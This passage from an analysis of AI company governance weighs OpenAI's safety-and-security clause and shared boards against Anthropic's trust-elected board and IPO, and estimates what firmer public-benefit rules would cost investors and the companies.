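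Broad measures of conduct can also miss the cases that matter. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor quoted by ABC News, says the real test comes when public benefit "becomes costly". Those moments are uncommon, and companies rarely publicise them. The public learned of the SSC's delays only through testimony in a lawsuit. Those delays are hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI resolves every tension in favour of money.

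A fairer test would compare decisions within OpenAI. Its directors must ignore profit on safety issues but may consider it when they decide on lobbying, and the company faces the same rivals and need for capital in both cases. If the directors gave profit as much weight on safety as on lobbying, the safety-and-security clause would have no effect. Outsiders can't make this comparison until OpenAI publishes the board's reasons for some decisions.

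For now, the need for capital seems to best explain why these companies resemble one another. A stronger rule might still help, but a company short of money will try to get rid of it.

### What firmer rules would cost

Investors may mind such rules less than companies fear. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public benefit duties could lead some investors to discount the stock. Five months later, with a trust-elected board majority in place, the offering and the private sale still came to about $107 billion, before the underwriters' extra shares. The shares sold at $83 and closed at $88.91 on 20 November. Nobody knows what they would have sold for without the trust, and buyers keen enough on AI may accept almost any terms.

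OpenAI's easiest improvement would be to separate its two boards. If outsiders replaced four of the nine shared directors on the Foundation's board, six of its eleven members would owe loyalty to the charity alone. OpenAI could do this without amending the company's certificate or taking anything from investors. The Foundation would lose some first-hand knowledge of the business and would need staff to make up for it, though it arguably needs such staff anyway.

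Anthropic could adopt public enforcement like OpenAI's by signing a contract that lets a state or an independent monitor enforce specific promises. The meetings, notices and experts' fees would cost very little compared with its computing bills. The serious drawback would be giving outsiders, including any future official with a political grudge against Anthropic, leverage over the company.

Giving the Foundation a larger stake would add little legal force to the mission, because the company's directors would owe the same duties as before. The Foundation would have far more to give away, but raising its stake from about 22% to 50% at a valuation of $1.25 trillion would take about $350 billion from other shareholders.

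Extending the safety-and-security clause would add the most legal force to the mission. If the clause also covered lobbying and military contracts, directors could no longer balance the mission against returns in those decisions. Shareholders would normally have to vote for such an amendment, and they would be giving up their claim to have their interests considered in those areas. OpenAI could get part of the benefit much more easily by publishing a definition of "safety and security issues" that resolves doubtful cases in the mission's favour.
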